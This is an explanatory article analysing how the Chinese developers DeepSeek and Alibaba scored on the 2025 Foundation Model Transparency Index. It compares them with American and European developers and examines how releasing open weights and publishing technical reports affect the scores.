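# How Chinese Foundation Model Developers Score on AI Transparency Indices

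## What does a transparency index measure, and which Chinese companies were scored?

An AI transparency index rates AI companies by how much they publish about their models, including what data they were trained on, who labeled it, how much computing power the training took, which tests the company ran, and what happens once people start using the models. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) run with colleagues at other American universities. Each company gets a score out of 100. The first two editions, in 2023 and 2024, covered no Chinese companies. The third came out on December 9, 2025, and was announced in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It scored 13 companies, two of them Chinese: the startup DeepSeek and the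 e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba.

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper that launched the project, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) note that building such a model takes immense amounts of data and computing, while adapting one takes far less. A few companies therefore build the models that thousands of firms and millions of consumers use. Those users depend on developers' choices that they could not see, which is much of the case for publishing those choices.

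Transparency here means public access to information about a model and the company that developed it. Machine-learning researchers also use the word in a different sense, for explaining why a model produced a particular output.

Transparency is also different from releasing the model, because a company can release a model and still publish very little about how it made it. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. A company releases open weights when it lets people download those numbers, whether or not it also releases the training data and code. Bommasani and colleagues place release on a gradient, from models that never leave the company, to models that outsiders reach only through a website or a programming interface (API), to models with downloadable weights, to models that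 also come with their training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights without the data.

### From disclosures to a score

Transparency is too vague to measure directly, so the FMTI uses a composite index, a method from the social sciences that breaks a quality into many small questions with definite answers and adds up the answers. The United Nations ranks countries this way in its Human Development Index. The FMTI has 100 of these questions, called indicators. Each indicator covers whether a company discloses one thing, such as the size of its training data, and is answered yes or no. A company's score is its number of yeses.

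Every indicator counts the same, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators the designers wrote for it. In the 2025 edition, twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its training data and three cover accountability, which includes whistleblower protection. A company therefore loses four times as many points for disclosing nothing about data acquisition as for disclosing nothing about accountability. That ratio reflects the designers' judgment about what matters, and another team could reasonably have chosen a different one.

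Bommasani and colleagues defend the yes-or-no format because a narrow criterion leaves scorers less room for subjective judgment. They acknowledge that a company that barely meets the standard gets the same point as one that far exceeds it, and that publishing something useful but incomplete earns the same zero as publishing nothing.

Companies can also earn points by disclosing that they don't do something. For example, one 2025 indicator concerns free API credits for outside researchers. Under the scoring rules in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a company gets the point if it either publishes its procedure for granting credits or states that it grants none. DeepSeek had done neither, so it scored zero on this indicator.

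A transparency score does not certify good conduct. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. They also expect some companies to game the index, for instance by adding minor details on the easiest indicators without becoming meaningfully more open. A zero means only that the scorers found no sufficient public statement, and the company's actual practices could be better or worse than its documents suggest.

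### Two editions without a Chinese company

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public documents themselves and scored ten companies, seven of them headquartered in the United States. The average score was 37. Meta scored highest with 54 and Amazon lowest with 12. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that some developers in East Asia were important enough to evaluate, but wrote that these often had not published enough to attempt an evaluation. This is an awkward reason to leave a company out of a transparency index, which is supposed to record opacity. It also means that the average of 37 probably overstated the industry's transparency.

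The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), came out in May 2024 and kept the same 100 indicators. The team had searched for the information itself in the first edition, but now asked each company to submit a transparency report listing its disclosures for every indicator. Companies could include previously unpublished facts. The team contacted 19 developers, including the Chinese startup 01.AI. Fourteen took part, but 01.AI did not.

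The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. Much of the increase came from new information that companies disclosed while taking part, which covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The 2024 scores therefore reflect only companies that were willing to cooperate, and they include these new disclosures.

### The 2025 design

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote most of the test for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Of its 100 indicators, 9 are unchanged, 55 are new, and 36 were made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The team kept the same three domains: upstream (the resources used to build the model), model (the model itself and its release) and downstream (its use and effects). Each contains several subdomains.

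| Domain | Points | Subdomains, with number of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition (12), data processing (3), data properties (5), compute (9), methods (3), other resources (2) |
| Model | 30 | Model information (4), model access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), model mitigations (5), release (8) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), post-deployment monitoring (7), model behavior policy (4), downstream mitigations (5), acceptable use policy (5), accountability (3) |

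"Compute" covers the hardware, computation, energy and water used in training. "Mitigations" are the measures a company takes against risks. Some of the new indicators cover topics that received little attention in 2023, such as synthetic data (training material that another model generated) and the protocols AI agents use to exchange messages with other software. Others are more about the company than the technology, including its organizational chart and commitments to governments.

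Several old indicators became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", a description Wan and colleagues no longer consider useful. Now the company has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behavior. It also has to release its code and prompts for its tests to count as reproducible.

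A few rules became less strict. A company now needs to name only its top five data sources in each category. If it lacks a figure because a supplier holds it, such as the energy use of a rented data center, it can earn the point by explaining this and naming the supplier.

Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and some of the drop must come from the harder test and the changed list of companies, which now included two that scored just 14. Wan and colleagues still interpret the drop as a real decline in transparency, and they have some evidence. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows that seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points and two gained.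 Transparency did decline somewhat, but we can't tell from the averages how much of the 17-point drop this explains. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no earlier scores, so the fair comparison for them is with the other companies scored in 2025.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since no 2026 edition had surfaced by early December 2026. The citation Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) also refers to the 2025 edition, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026.

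### One point from start to finish

Indicator 16, for example, scores whether a company discloses the size of the data it used to build its model. The company must give a separate figure for each kind of data, in suitable units such as tokens (the word fragments into which a language model divides text), precise to one significant figure. Data that the company collected but never trained on doesn't count.

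DeepSeek did not submit a report, so the FMTI team compiled one from public sources: company websites, code repositories, research papers, model documentation and regulatory filings. A Chinese-speaking team member handled material that was not in English. In parallel, the team ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, to search the same kinds of sources for the same information. People then checked the agent's results because some looked relevant but weren't.

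For each of the six companies that had sent no report, the agent found more than the human searchers on 8 to 17 indicators and less on 4 to 16. For Alibaba, each search found more than the other on 16 indicators. Either search alone would have left gaps, and the two together probably left some too.

The team had two documents on the size of DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek-R1, the model under assessment, was developed from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The V3 technical report (a developer's own paper on how it built and tested a model) gives 14.8 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. A paper on R1 in *Nature* adds about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens, which is around 0.03% of the V3 figure. The team concluded that the two sources together gave a sufficiently precise total and awarded DeepSeek the point.

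Two members of the team independently scored every indicator for all 13 companies, a total of 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was a little over 85% in each of the earlier editions. Two people who said yes at random to 40% of the indicators would agree about half the time, so 89.4% is well above chance. This shows that the scorers read the rules in much the same way, but not that the evidence was complete, because both worked from the same file.

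The team then sent all 13 companies, including the six that had supplied no report, their provisional scores with the reasons, and allowed a week for a first reply. Long email exchanges and video meetings often followed. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points between the provisional and final versions. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. The evidence could also change during this period. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, after the first round of scoring had ended in August, so the final file on indicator 16 contains material that the scorers cannot have had at the start.

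The team finalized the scores between September and December and sent each company its report for a last check before release. Companies that had written their own reports scored considerably higher than the rest.

DeepSeek scored zero on indicator 1, even though it had published a fair amount about its data. To earn this point, a company has to make clear which of seven methods it used to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data, paying people to create it or generating it with models. DeepSeek stated that V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data, and a separate policy page mentions public and licensed data. But the scorers could not tell whether the e-books came from crawling or from an existing dataset, and they found no full account of the data DeepSeek added between V3 and R1. DeepSeek also scored zero on indicator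 2, which covers the five largest public datasets, because the scorers found no information about them.

### Which companies the team approached

In late April 2025 the team contacted 23 developers. It considered only companies, not universities or non-profits, and only those that had released a foundation model in 2025. Seven agreed to submit reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had taken part the year before. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

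In 2024, that would have limited the index to seven companies. This time, the team also scored six others because of their importance to the field. It chose xAI and Anthropic for their position at the technical frontier, Midjourney to represent image models, Mistral to represent Europe, and DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers.

Ten companies received no score, and Wan and colleagues name nine of them. Two did not respond, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Stability AI. The other seven declined, including two Chinese companies, Baidu and 01.AI, along with Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons they were given. One company did not see itself as an AI developer, one thought this sort of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, and one was too busy. They don't say which company gave which reason, so we can't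 tell whether any of these came from Baidu or 01.AI. Other well-known Chinese developers, such as Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, are not among the 13 scored companies or the nine named ones.

No Chinese company submitted a report. The FMTI team chose to assess DeepSeek and Alibaba anyway. It did not assess Baidu, Zhipu AI or 01.AI, so they have no scores, which is different from scoring low. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba are not evidence that those companies were more willing to cooperate, and two companies are a small sample of China's industry.

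Each company's FMTI score covers one model, its flagship as of May 2025, chosen for the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its influence on society. DeepSeek's flagship was R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Alibaba's was Qwen 3. Both models have open weights and take in and produce only text. DeepSeek received 32 points and Alibaba 26.

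## What did DeepSeek and Alibaba score?

DeepSeek's 32 points put it eighth among the 13 companies, and Alibaba's 26 put it tenth.

| Rank | Company | Headquarters | Flagship model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| 2 | Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | 72 |
| 3 | AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | 66 |
| 4 | Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | 46 |
| 5 | Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | 41 |
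| 6 | Amazon | US | Nova Premier | 39 |
| 7 | OpenAI | US | o3 | 35 |
| 8 | **DeepSeek** | China | DeepSeek-R1 | **32** |
| 9 | Meta | US | Llama 4 | 31 |
| 10 | **Alibaba** | China | Qwen 3 | **26** |
| 11 | Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 |
| 12 (tie) | Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | 14 |
| 12 (tie) | xAI | US | Grok 3 | 14 |

The average is 40.69 and the median, OpenAI's score, is 35, so both Chinese companies finished in the lower half. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs raise the average a lot. The other ten companies average 29.6, which is between Alibaba's score and DeepSeek's. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into those top three, a middle group of seven that runs from Anthropic down to Alibaba, and a bottom group of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI.

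Bommasani and colleagues write on the index's results page that DeepSeek and Alibaba both score poorly despite releasing open weights. That is fair in absolute terms, since neither company earned a third of the 100 available points. But DeepSeek's score is unremarkable among large developers, at one point above Meta's and three below OpenAI's. Alibaba's is the lowest in the middle group.

Gaps of one or three points don't mean much, since the two scorers initially disagreed on an average of 10.6 indicators per company.

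A few figures in the text of the 2025 paper conflict with these totals. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, and in another they give an average of 25.3 for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. That average is 29.7 when calculated from the totals in the table. The published overall average of 40.69 also matches the table's totals, but not the alternative scores for Anthropic and Meta.

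### Where the points came from

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* and its matching report on DeepSeek list the points that add up to each company's total for the three domains.

| Domain | Points available | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Average of all 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 11 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | 14 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | 7 | 8 | 17.8 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 26 | 40.7 |

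DeepSeek scored above average on the resources used to build its model and about average on the model itself. On the model's use and effects (the downstream category), DeepSeek scored 7 points, tied for the lowest in the index, and Alibaba scored 8.

DeepSeek and Alibaba average 29 points, about 12 below the overall average, and about 10 of those 12 points are in the downstream domain. If each company had earned an average downstream score and kept its other points, DeepSeek would have scored about 43 and ranked fifth, ahead of Google, and Alibaba would have scored about 36.

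DeepSeek earned 32% of the upstream points and 19% of the downstream ones, whereas companies on average did better downstream (49%) than upstream (27%). Alibaba scored low in both, at 18% upstream and 22% downstream.

Alibaba earned 6 of the 34 upstream points, which is the median score. Its score looks weaker against the average, which IBM pulled up by earning all 34. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most 3 each.

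### How much the two companies overlap

Wan and colleagues also counted how many indicators each pair of companies scored the same on. DeepSeek and Alibaba match on 88 of the 100 indicators. Of the 78 pairs, only Midjourney and xAI match as often.

DeepSeek scored 32, six points more than Alibaba, and the two companies differ on 12 indicators, so DeepSeek earned nine of those 12 points and Alibaba earned three. DeepSeek's other 23 points were on indicators where Alibaba also scored. Neither company earned a point on the remaining 65 indicators. Counting the indicators one by one in the two transparency reports gives the same result.

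| Domain | Both earned | Only DeepSeek | Only Alibaba | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 6 | 5 | 0 | 23 |
| Model | 11 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Downstream | 6 | 1 | 2 | 27 |
| Total | 23 | 9 | 3 | 65 |

A high match rate is less impressive when most of the matches are indicators on which both companies scored zero. Midjourney and xAI earned 14 points each, so they had to match on at least 72 of the 100 indicators, and they earned only 8 of the same points. DeepSeek and Alibaba could have matched on as few as 42 indicators, and would have matched on about 59 if their points had been distributed at random.

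DeepSeek and Alibaba have 23 points in common, out of Alibaba's 26. Some of these were easy to get. All 13 companies earned four of them, for a change log, terms of use, a description of permitted users, and a description of permitted uses. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's capabilities. But many of the shared points depend on information that other large developers withheld.

The 23 points cover roughly the same topics as a typical technical report. In the upstream domain, both companies disclosed the size of their training data, the sources and purpose of their synthetic data, who provided the computing power, and the stages of training and the aim of each. In the model domain, both released their weights, described the model's basic properties, detailed architecture and the earlier models it came from, and listed the capabilities they had optimized for. They also earned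 points there for their capability tests, agent protocols, future plans, distribution channels, change logs and terms of use.

On the downstream indicators, both companies earned points for describing how they want the model to respond and for letting users see its reasoning. The other four points were for permitted users, permitted uses, how the company enforces its rules, and commitments to government. Both earned the government commitments point by taking part in the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework.

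OpenAI finished only three points above DeepSeek, but the two companies publish very different things. They received the same score on just 53 indicators, which means DeepSeek earned 22 points that OpenAI did not, OpenAI earned 25 that DeepSeek did not, and both earned the same 10. IBM earned every point that DeepSeek or Alibaba did.

### The 12 points that separate them

| Indicator | Who earned it | What that company disclosed | What the other company disclosed |
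|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing methods | DeepSeek | Filtering out personal data, hate speech, spam and other material | A data-labeling system, but not the specific processing methods |
| Data processing purpose | DeepSeek | The reasons for the filtering, such as privacy and safety | No specific purposes |
| Training time | DeepSeek | Days and chip-hours | An efficiency gain, but no overall duration |
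| Training hardware | DeepSeek | Type and number of chips | Nothing |
| Internal compute allocation | DeepSeek | Chip-hours for each training stage | Nothing |
| List of risks | DeepSeek | Risks such as false answers, privacy and bias | Scattered references to safety |
| List of mitigations | DeepSeek | Further training that rewards harmless answers | Nothing |
| Quantization (the numerical precision at which the model runs) | DeepSeek | Precision for downloads and for its own API | Precision for downloads, but not for its cloud service |
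| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | DeepSeek | A one-sentence default | Nothing |
| Versioning protocol | Alibaba | How it labels versions and how much notice it gives before retiring them | Dated versions, but not how it retires them |
| Protections for outside developers | Alibaba | A content-moderation service and defenses against attacks | Nothing |
| Protections for business customers | Alibaba | Private networks, data controls and support for privacy laws | Nothing |

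Five of DeepSeek's nine extra points are upstream, because it published more than Alibaba about how it built its model. Three of those five concern computing power. All three of Alibaba's extra points come from Alibaba Cloud's documentation. A company that rents out models to other businesses has to tell them when it will retire a version and how it protects their data, and Alibaba got credit for publishing that.

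Several of the 12 decisions were close. DeepSeek received the point for internal compute allocation although it gave figures by training stage, and the scoring rules call for the amount of computing power each team received. It received the system prompt point for the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" in its API documentation. Alibaba missed the quantization point because it did not state the precision for one distribution channel. If the scorers had decided only these three indicators the other way, DeepSeek would still have led by 30 to 27.

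Of the six companies that had supplied no report, Wan and colleagues name Anthropic and DeepSeek, but not Alibaba, as ones that still engaged with the team after receiving their provisional scores. They don't report how many points DeepSeek gained from the exchange, so we can't tell how much of its six-point lead over Alibaba came from replying.

### Comparing China with the United States

The two Chinese companies average 29 points and the nine American ones average 43. Much of the gap comes from IBM and Writer. Without IBM, the American average falls to 36.5, and without either company it falls to 31.4. The American scores range from 14 to 95, and the two lowest-scoring companies in the index, Midjourney and xAI, are American.

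Two companies are too few to represent a country. The nine American companies form 36 possible pairs, and nine of those pairs, all of which include Midjourney or xAI, average 29 points or less. Two American companies picked at random would therefore have a one-in-four chance of scoring no higher on average than China's two.

Wan and colleagues warn that their data cannot support detailed conclusions about geography. Their main comparison was between the nine American companies and the other four, so that each group had at least four members. The other four average 35.5, but this average is not very informative either, because the group includes both AI21 Labs, which scored 66, and Mistral, which scored 18.

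They also write that American companies did better on average in every subdomain, but their own results contradict this. In the model information subdomain, which covers things such as model size and architecture, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned three of the four points. The nine American companies averaged 1.2, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, OpenAI and xAI earned none. The Chinese companies were also ahead of the American average on model access and capabilities, but far behind on what happens after release. For example, neither earned any of the seven points for post-deployment monitoring, while the American companies averaged 3.4.

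The effect of a company's country on its score is also hard to separate from the effect of participation. Six of the nine American companies wrote their own transparency reports, and neither Chinese company did. The three American companies that did not, Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI, average 24.7 points, lower than the Chinese average. Five companies are too few to show that Chinese developers are more open, but this comparison means the 14-point gap is only weak evidence that they are more secretive.

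## Where did releasing model weights raise the scores?

The FMTI has a single indicator for open weights, so publishing R1 and Qwen 3 directly earned DeepSeek and Alibaba one point each. Release also helped indirectly, because the downloadable files reveal a few other things the index scores. Both companies also published a technical report with their model, which earned points they could also have earned with a closed model.

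The table groups every point the two companies earned in the model domain, plus the downstream point for visible reasoning, by what earned it. The points in the last group come from ordinary product documentation and policies, which companies with closed models also publish.

| What earned the point | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release itself | 1 | 1 | Open weights |
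| Information that comes with a release | 3 | 3 | Basic properties (including size), detailed architecture, visible reasoning |
| The technical report | 4 | 3 | Earlier models it came from, capabilities optimized for, capability tests; for DeepSeek also the list of mitigations |
| Product documentation and policies | 7 | 6 | Agent protocols, change log, future plans, distribution channels, terms of use; for DeepSeek also the list of risks and quantization; for Alibaba also the versioning protocol |
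| Total | 15 | 13 | |

To earn the open-weights point, a company has to let the public download the weights for free. It may restrict who can download them, as long as it says so. DeepSeek uses the MIT license and Alibaba the Apache 2.0 license, both of which allow commercial use and modification, but a stricter license would have earned the same point.

The clearest indirect effect is on the indicator for detailed architecture, which requires the company to describe the model in enough detail for an outsider to implement it. A configuration file meets this requirement. Open releases normally include this short text file because it tells software how to assemble the downloaded weights into a working model. In its reports on DeepSeek and Alibaba, Stanford CRFM cites only this file as evidence for awarding the point.

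Basic properties are the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and general architecture. The scorers took most of this information from the two companies' papers, but they could also have found it in the downloads. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen 3 model has 235 billion, of which it uses 22 billion at a time.

The visible reasoning indicator depends less on releasing weights. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 or Qwen 3 can see all of its reasoning, so the developer can't hide it. But a company with a closed model can also earn this point by showing users the reasoning or a summary of it. Anthropic did, since it earned all four points in the subdomain that contains this indicator.

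The points for technical reports depend on what the companies chose to write. DeepSeek explains in its paper that R1 came from V3-Base through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Alibaba explains in its paper which smaller Qwen 3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones. It also lists the skills it worked on in post-training, such as following formats and using tools, and that list could not be derived from the weights.

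Papers matter even more outside the model domain. Nine of DeepSeek's 11 upstream points and five of Alibaba's six come from papers, including the points for the size of the training data. Each company's point for describing how it wants the model to respond also comes from papers. Across all three domains, papers account for 14 of DeepSeek's points and nine of Alibaba's, while the release and its accompanying information account for four points for each company.

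### Closed models that earned similar points

DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned three of the four points (75%) for model information. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed, all scored 0%.

Writer also scored 75%, with a closed model. It earned the points for basic properties and earlier models. It earned a third point, which DeepSeek and Alibaba both missed, for publishing how much time and computation its model needs for a specified task on specified hardware. So a developer can earn most of these points by documenting its model, without releasing the weights.

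Writer did not earn the point for detailed architecture, however. Only the five companies with open weights did: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. A closed developer could have earned it by publishing a configuration file or an equally detailed description, but none of the eight did. In practice, open weights were worth two points in 2025, and usually three, since Writer was the only closed developer to earn the point for basic properties.

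Scores elsewhere in the model domain can easily offset the advantage of releasing weights. OpenAI earned no points for model information or model access, yet it scored 13 in the domain, between DeepSeek's 14 and Alibaba's 12. It made up the difference on risks and mitigations, where it earned seven of ten points, compared with two for DeepSeek and none for Alibaba.

### Open and closed averages

The five companies with open flagship models average 50 points, and the eight with closed ones average 34.9. Wan and colleagues found that open developers scored higher in every domain. They also write that in each of the three editions, the top scorer had an open flagship and the bottom scorer had a closed one.

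Very little of this 15-point gap comes from the weights or what they reveal. The indicators for open weights, basic properties and detailed architecture together account for 2.9 points of it. The upstream domain contributes the most. It covers data, computing power and training methods, which a company has to describe separately from releasing the weights.

A few companies also have a large effect on the averages. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while the other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 29.7. The closed developers average 29.6 without Writer, so removing the top three companies in the index removes almost all of the open developers' advantage. The median score is higher for closed developers (37) than for open ones (32).

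Dropping the three highest scores is a somewhat arbitrary test, because two of them belong to the smaller group. Separating the companies by business focus makes more sense. Wan and colleagues class IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon as enterprise-focused, meaning that each sells API access to its flagship model and has no consumer app. They suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build on it. These four companies average 68 points and the other nine average 28.6, a much bigger gap than the one between open and closed developers. Among those nine, the three open developers average 29.7 and the six closed ones average 28.

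Among the six companies that did not write their own transparency report, the two open developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, average 29, and the four with closed flagships (Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) average 23. Half of that six-point gap comes from the three points for open weights, basic properties and detailed architecture, which both Chinese companies earned and none of the other four did. Releasing weights therefore probably adds around three points, but the 15-point gap mostly reflects how much IBM and AI21 Labs chose to document.

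IBM earned the same points for releasing its model as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it also disclosed its data sources, energy use, costs and test results. It was the only company to publish code for both training and running its model. DeepSeek published code for running R1 but not for training it, so it scored zero on the indicator that required both.

### Three companies whose scores fell

Mistral's FMTI score fell from 55 points in 2024, when the index assessed the open Mistral 7B, to 18 in 2025, when it assessed the closed Mistral Medium 3. But the open-weights indicator accounts for only one of the 37 lost points. Another 15 were lost on the upstream indicators, where Mistral's score fell to zero.

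Much of that upstream information concerns training data, which Mistral withholds even for its open models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* cites a help page where Mistral writes, "We do not communicate on our training datasets," and explains that it keeps the datasets and training methods private for both its open-source and commercial models. If Mistral had released Medium 3's weights and published nothing else, it would probably have gained the same three points as other open developers, for a total of 21.

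The rest of the fall has several possible causes. For example, the 2025 test was harder, and Mistral wrote its own transparency report in 2024 but not in 2025. We can't tell how many points Mistral lost to each change, so the drop from 55 to 18 is weak evidence about the effect of closing a model.

Meta kept its weights open and wrote its own report in both years, but its score fell from 60 to 31. In 2024 the FMTI scored Llama 2, which had a detailed technical report. Meta did not publish one for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025. The information it stopped disclosing included the stages of training and the aim of each, for which DeepSeek and Alibaba each received two points. Some of Meta's loss must come from the stricter indicators, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of it to information that Meta published for Llama 2 and withheld for Llama 4.

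AI21 Labs' 2024 flagship, Jurassic-2, was available only through an API, while its 2025 flagship, Jamba 1.6, has open weights, yet the company's score fell slightly. For example, it disclosed the size of its training data for Jurassic-2 but not for Jamba 1.6. Only one company moved in each direction, and the test differed each year, so these cases can't show precisely how much releasing weights affects a score. They do show that scores can change a lot without any change in openness, and that a company can open its model and still disclose less than before.

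### Is one point too few?

The index gives a company as many points for releasing its model weights as for publishing a change log, which seems low given how useful weights are. Researchers who have the weights can test a model without the company's permission, examine its internals, retrain it, and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat their experiments. They can also check some of the developer's claims, whereas they usually have to take a written disclosure on trust.

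Some indicators also fit open models badly. One gives a point for disclosing the measures a company takes to prevent theft or unauthorized release of its weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored zero, although anyone can download the weights of R1 and Qwen 3. Either company could have earned the point by stating that it had no such measures. Both also scored zero for not publishing how much time and computation their models need for a specified task, although outsiders with suitable hardware can measure this.

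A third example is the indicator for giving researchers free API credits, on which both companies scored zero. Although the models are free to download, credits would still help researchers without a powerful server, because R1's weights take up roughly 670 gigabytes at the precision DeepSeek distributes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. If the index had given both companies the points on all three indicators, DeepSeek would have scored 35 and Alibaba 29, so the indicators' poor fit explains little of their low totals.

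The main argument for making the release of weights count for little in the score is that it leaves much of the information about a model unpublished. Researchers with the weights can sometimes get the model to repeat passages it memorized, but they can't recover a full list of its data sources or find out who labeled the data and what they were paid.

Weights also don't show how people use a model. Releasing them can make usage harder to track, because the developer doesn't see what happens on other people's machines. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous abilities, but their results don't show whether the company ran such tests before release or what it would have done if the model had failed.

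How much an index should reward the release of model weights depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to study a model's behavior would reasonably value the weights more than dozens of written disclosures, but a data worker or copyright holder would learn almost nothing from the weights. Since the FMTI aims to measure what companies disclose, it makes sense to give few points for releasing weights, though it is hard to defend exactly one point as the right number.

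Giving open weights more points would change the rankings more than the share of available points each company earned. If open weights were worth ten points instead of one, DeepSeek would have 41 points, level with Google, and Alibaba would have 35, level with OpenAI. But the maximum would then be 109, so DeepSeek would have earned 38% of the available points and Alibaba 32%.

### What a closed Qwen flagship would lose

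Alibaba has since kept some of its most capable models closed. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, then its largest model, through its cloud and chat services without publishing the weights, though it still releases other Qwen models openly. DeepSeek has kept publishing its weights, including those of DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025.

A future edition of the FMTI could therefore score Alibaba on a closed model, even if Alibaba also has open ones. The FMTI scored Mistral on Medium 3, a closed model, when Mistral also had open models. The table groups Alibaba's 26 points by how much they depend on the release of Qwen 3.

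| Effect of a closed flagship | Points | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain to be lost | 2 | Open weights, detailed architecture |
| Safe only if Alibaba still shares the information | 2 | Basic properties, visible reasoning |
| Safe only if Alibaba still publishes a similar technical report | 9 | Training data size, sources and purpose of synthetic data, training stages and their aims, earlier models, capabilities optimized for, capability tests, desired responses |
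| Little or no effect | 13 | Compute provider, agent protocols, versioning, change log, future plans, distribution channels, terms of use, protections for developers and for businesses, permitted users, permitted uses, enforcement, government commitments |

If Alibaba stopped releasing the model's weights but kept documenting everything else, its score would fall by only about two points, to 24. If it also hid the model's size and reasoning, the score would fall to 22.

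The technical report matters far more. Without the report or a substitute, Alibaba would keep only 13 points, one fewer than Midjourney and xAI. Alibaba would probably still publish capability tests, as nearly every company did, and that would tie it with them at 14.

The 13 safer points mostly come from Alibaba Cloud's documentation, terms of service and other public statements. Alibaba could even earn the missing quantization point more easily with a closed model, because if the cloud were the only distribution channel, it would have to state the model's precision only there.

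## What was missing on training data, labor and compute?

DeepSeek missed 23 of the 34 upstream points and Alibaba missed 28. About six in ten of those points concern training data, on which the two companies published similar amounts. DeepSeek published much more than Alibaba about computing power.

| Subdomain | Indicators | DeepSeek | Alibaba | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | 2 | 2 | Sources and purpose of synthetic data |
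| Data processing | 3 | 2 | 0 | Methods and their purpose |
| Data properties | 5 | 1 | 1 | Data size |
| Compute | 9 | 4 | 1 | Provider; for DeepSeek also training time, hardware and internal allocation |
| Methods | 3 | 2 | 2 | Training stages and the aim of each |
| Other resources | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Total | 34 | 11 | 6 | |

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may keep their computing resources secret for competitive reasons. But IBM earned all 34 points in the same industry, so developers evidently have some choice about what they disclose.

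### Where the data came from

Both companies earned 17% of the data acquisition points, which was also the median. The average was higher, at 31%, because AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer each earned more than half of the points. No other company did.

DeepSeek scored zero on the first indicator, data acquisition methods. It had mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed datasets, but Stanford CRFM objects that this "does not disambiguate crawling vs existing public datasets". DeepSeek could have collected the e-books itself or downloaded someone else's collection, and a publisher would want to know which.

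DeepSeek's statements are also hard to reconcile. In a supplement to the R1 paper, it writes that V3-Base was trained only on plain web pages and e-books. Its policy page, which covers DeepSeek models in general, mentions proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. The licensed data may have been the e-books, or it may have been used to train other models. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly.

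The zero is therefore defensible, but DeepSeek came close to a sufficient answer. The FMTI's sample of one is only two sentences long. It lists crawling, licensing and synthetic data as the methods used, and rules out human-written data and data from the company's own products. Alibaba was further away, because the Qwen3 technical report lists kinds of content, such as code, books and multilingual text, but doesn't make clear how Alibaba obtained most of it.

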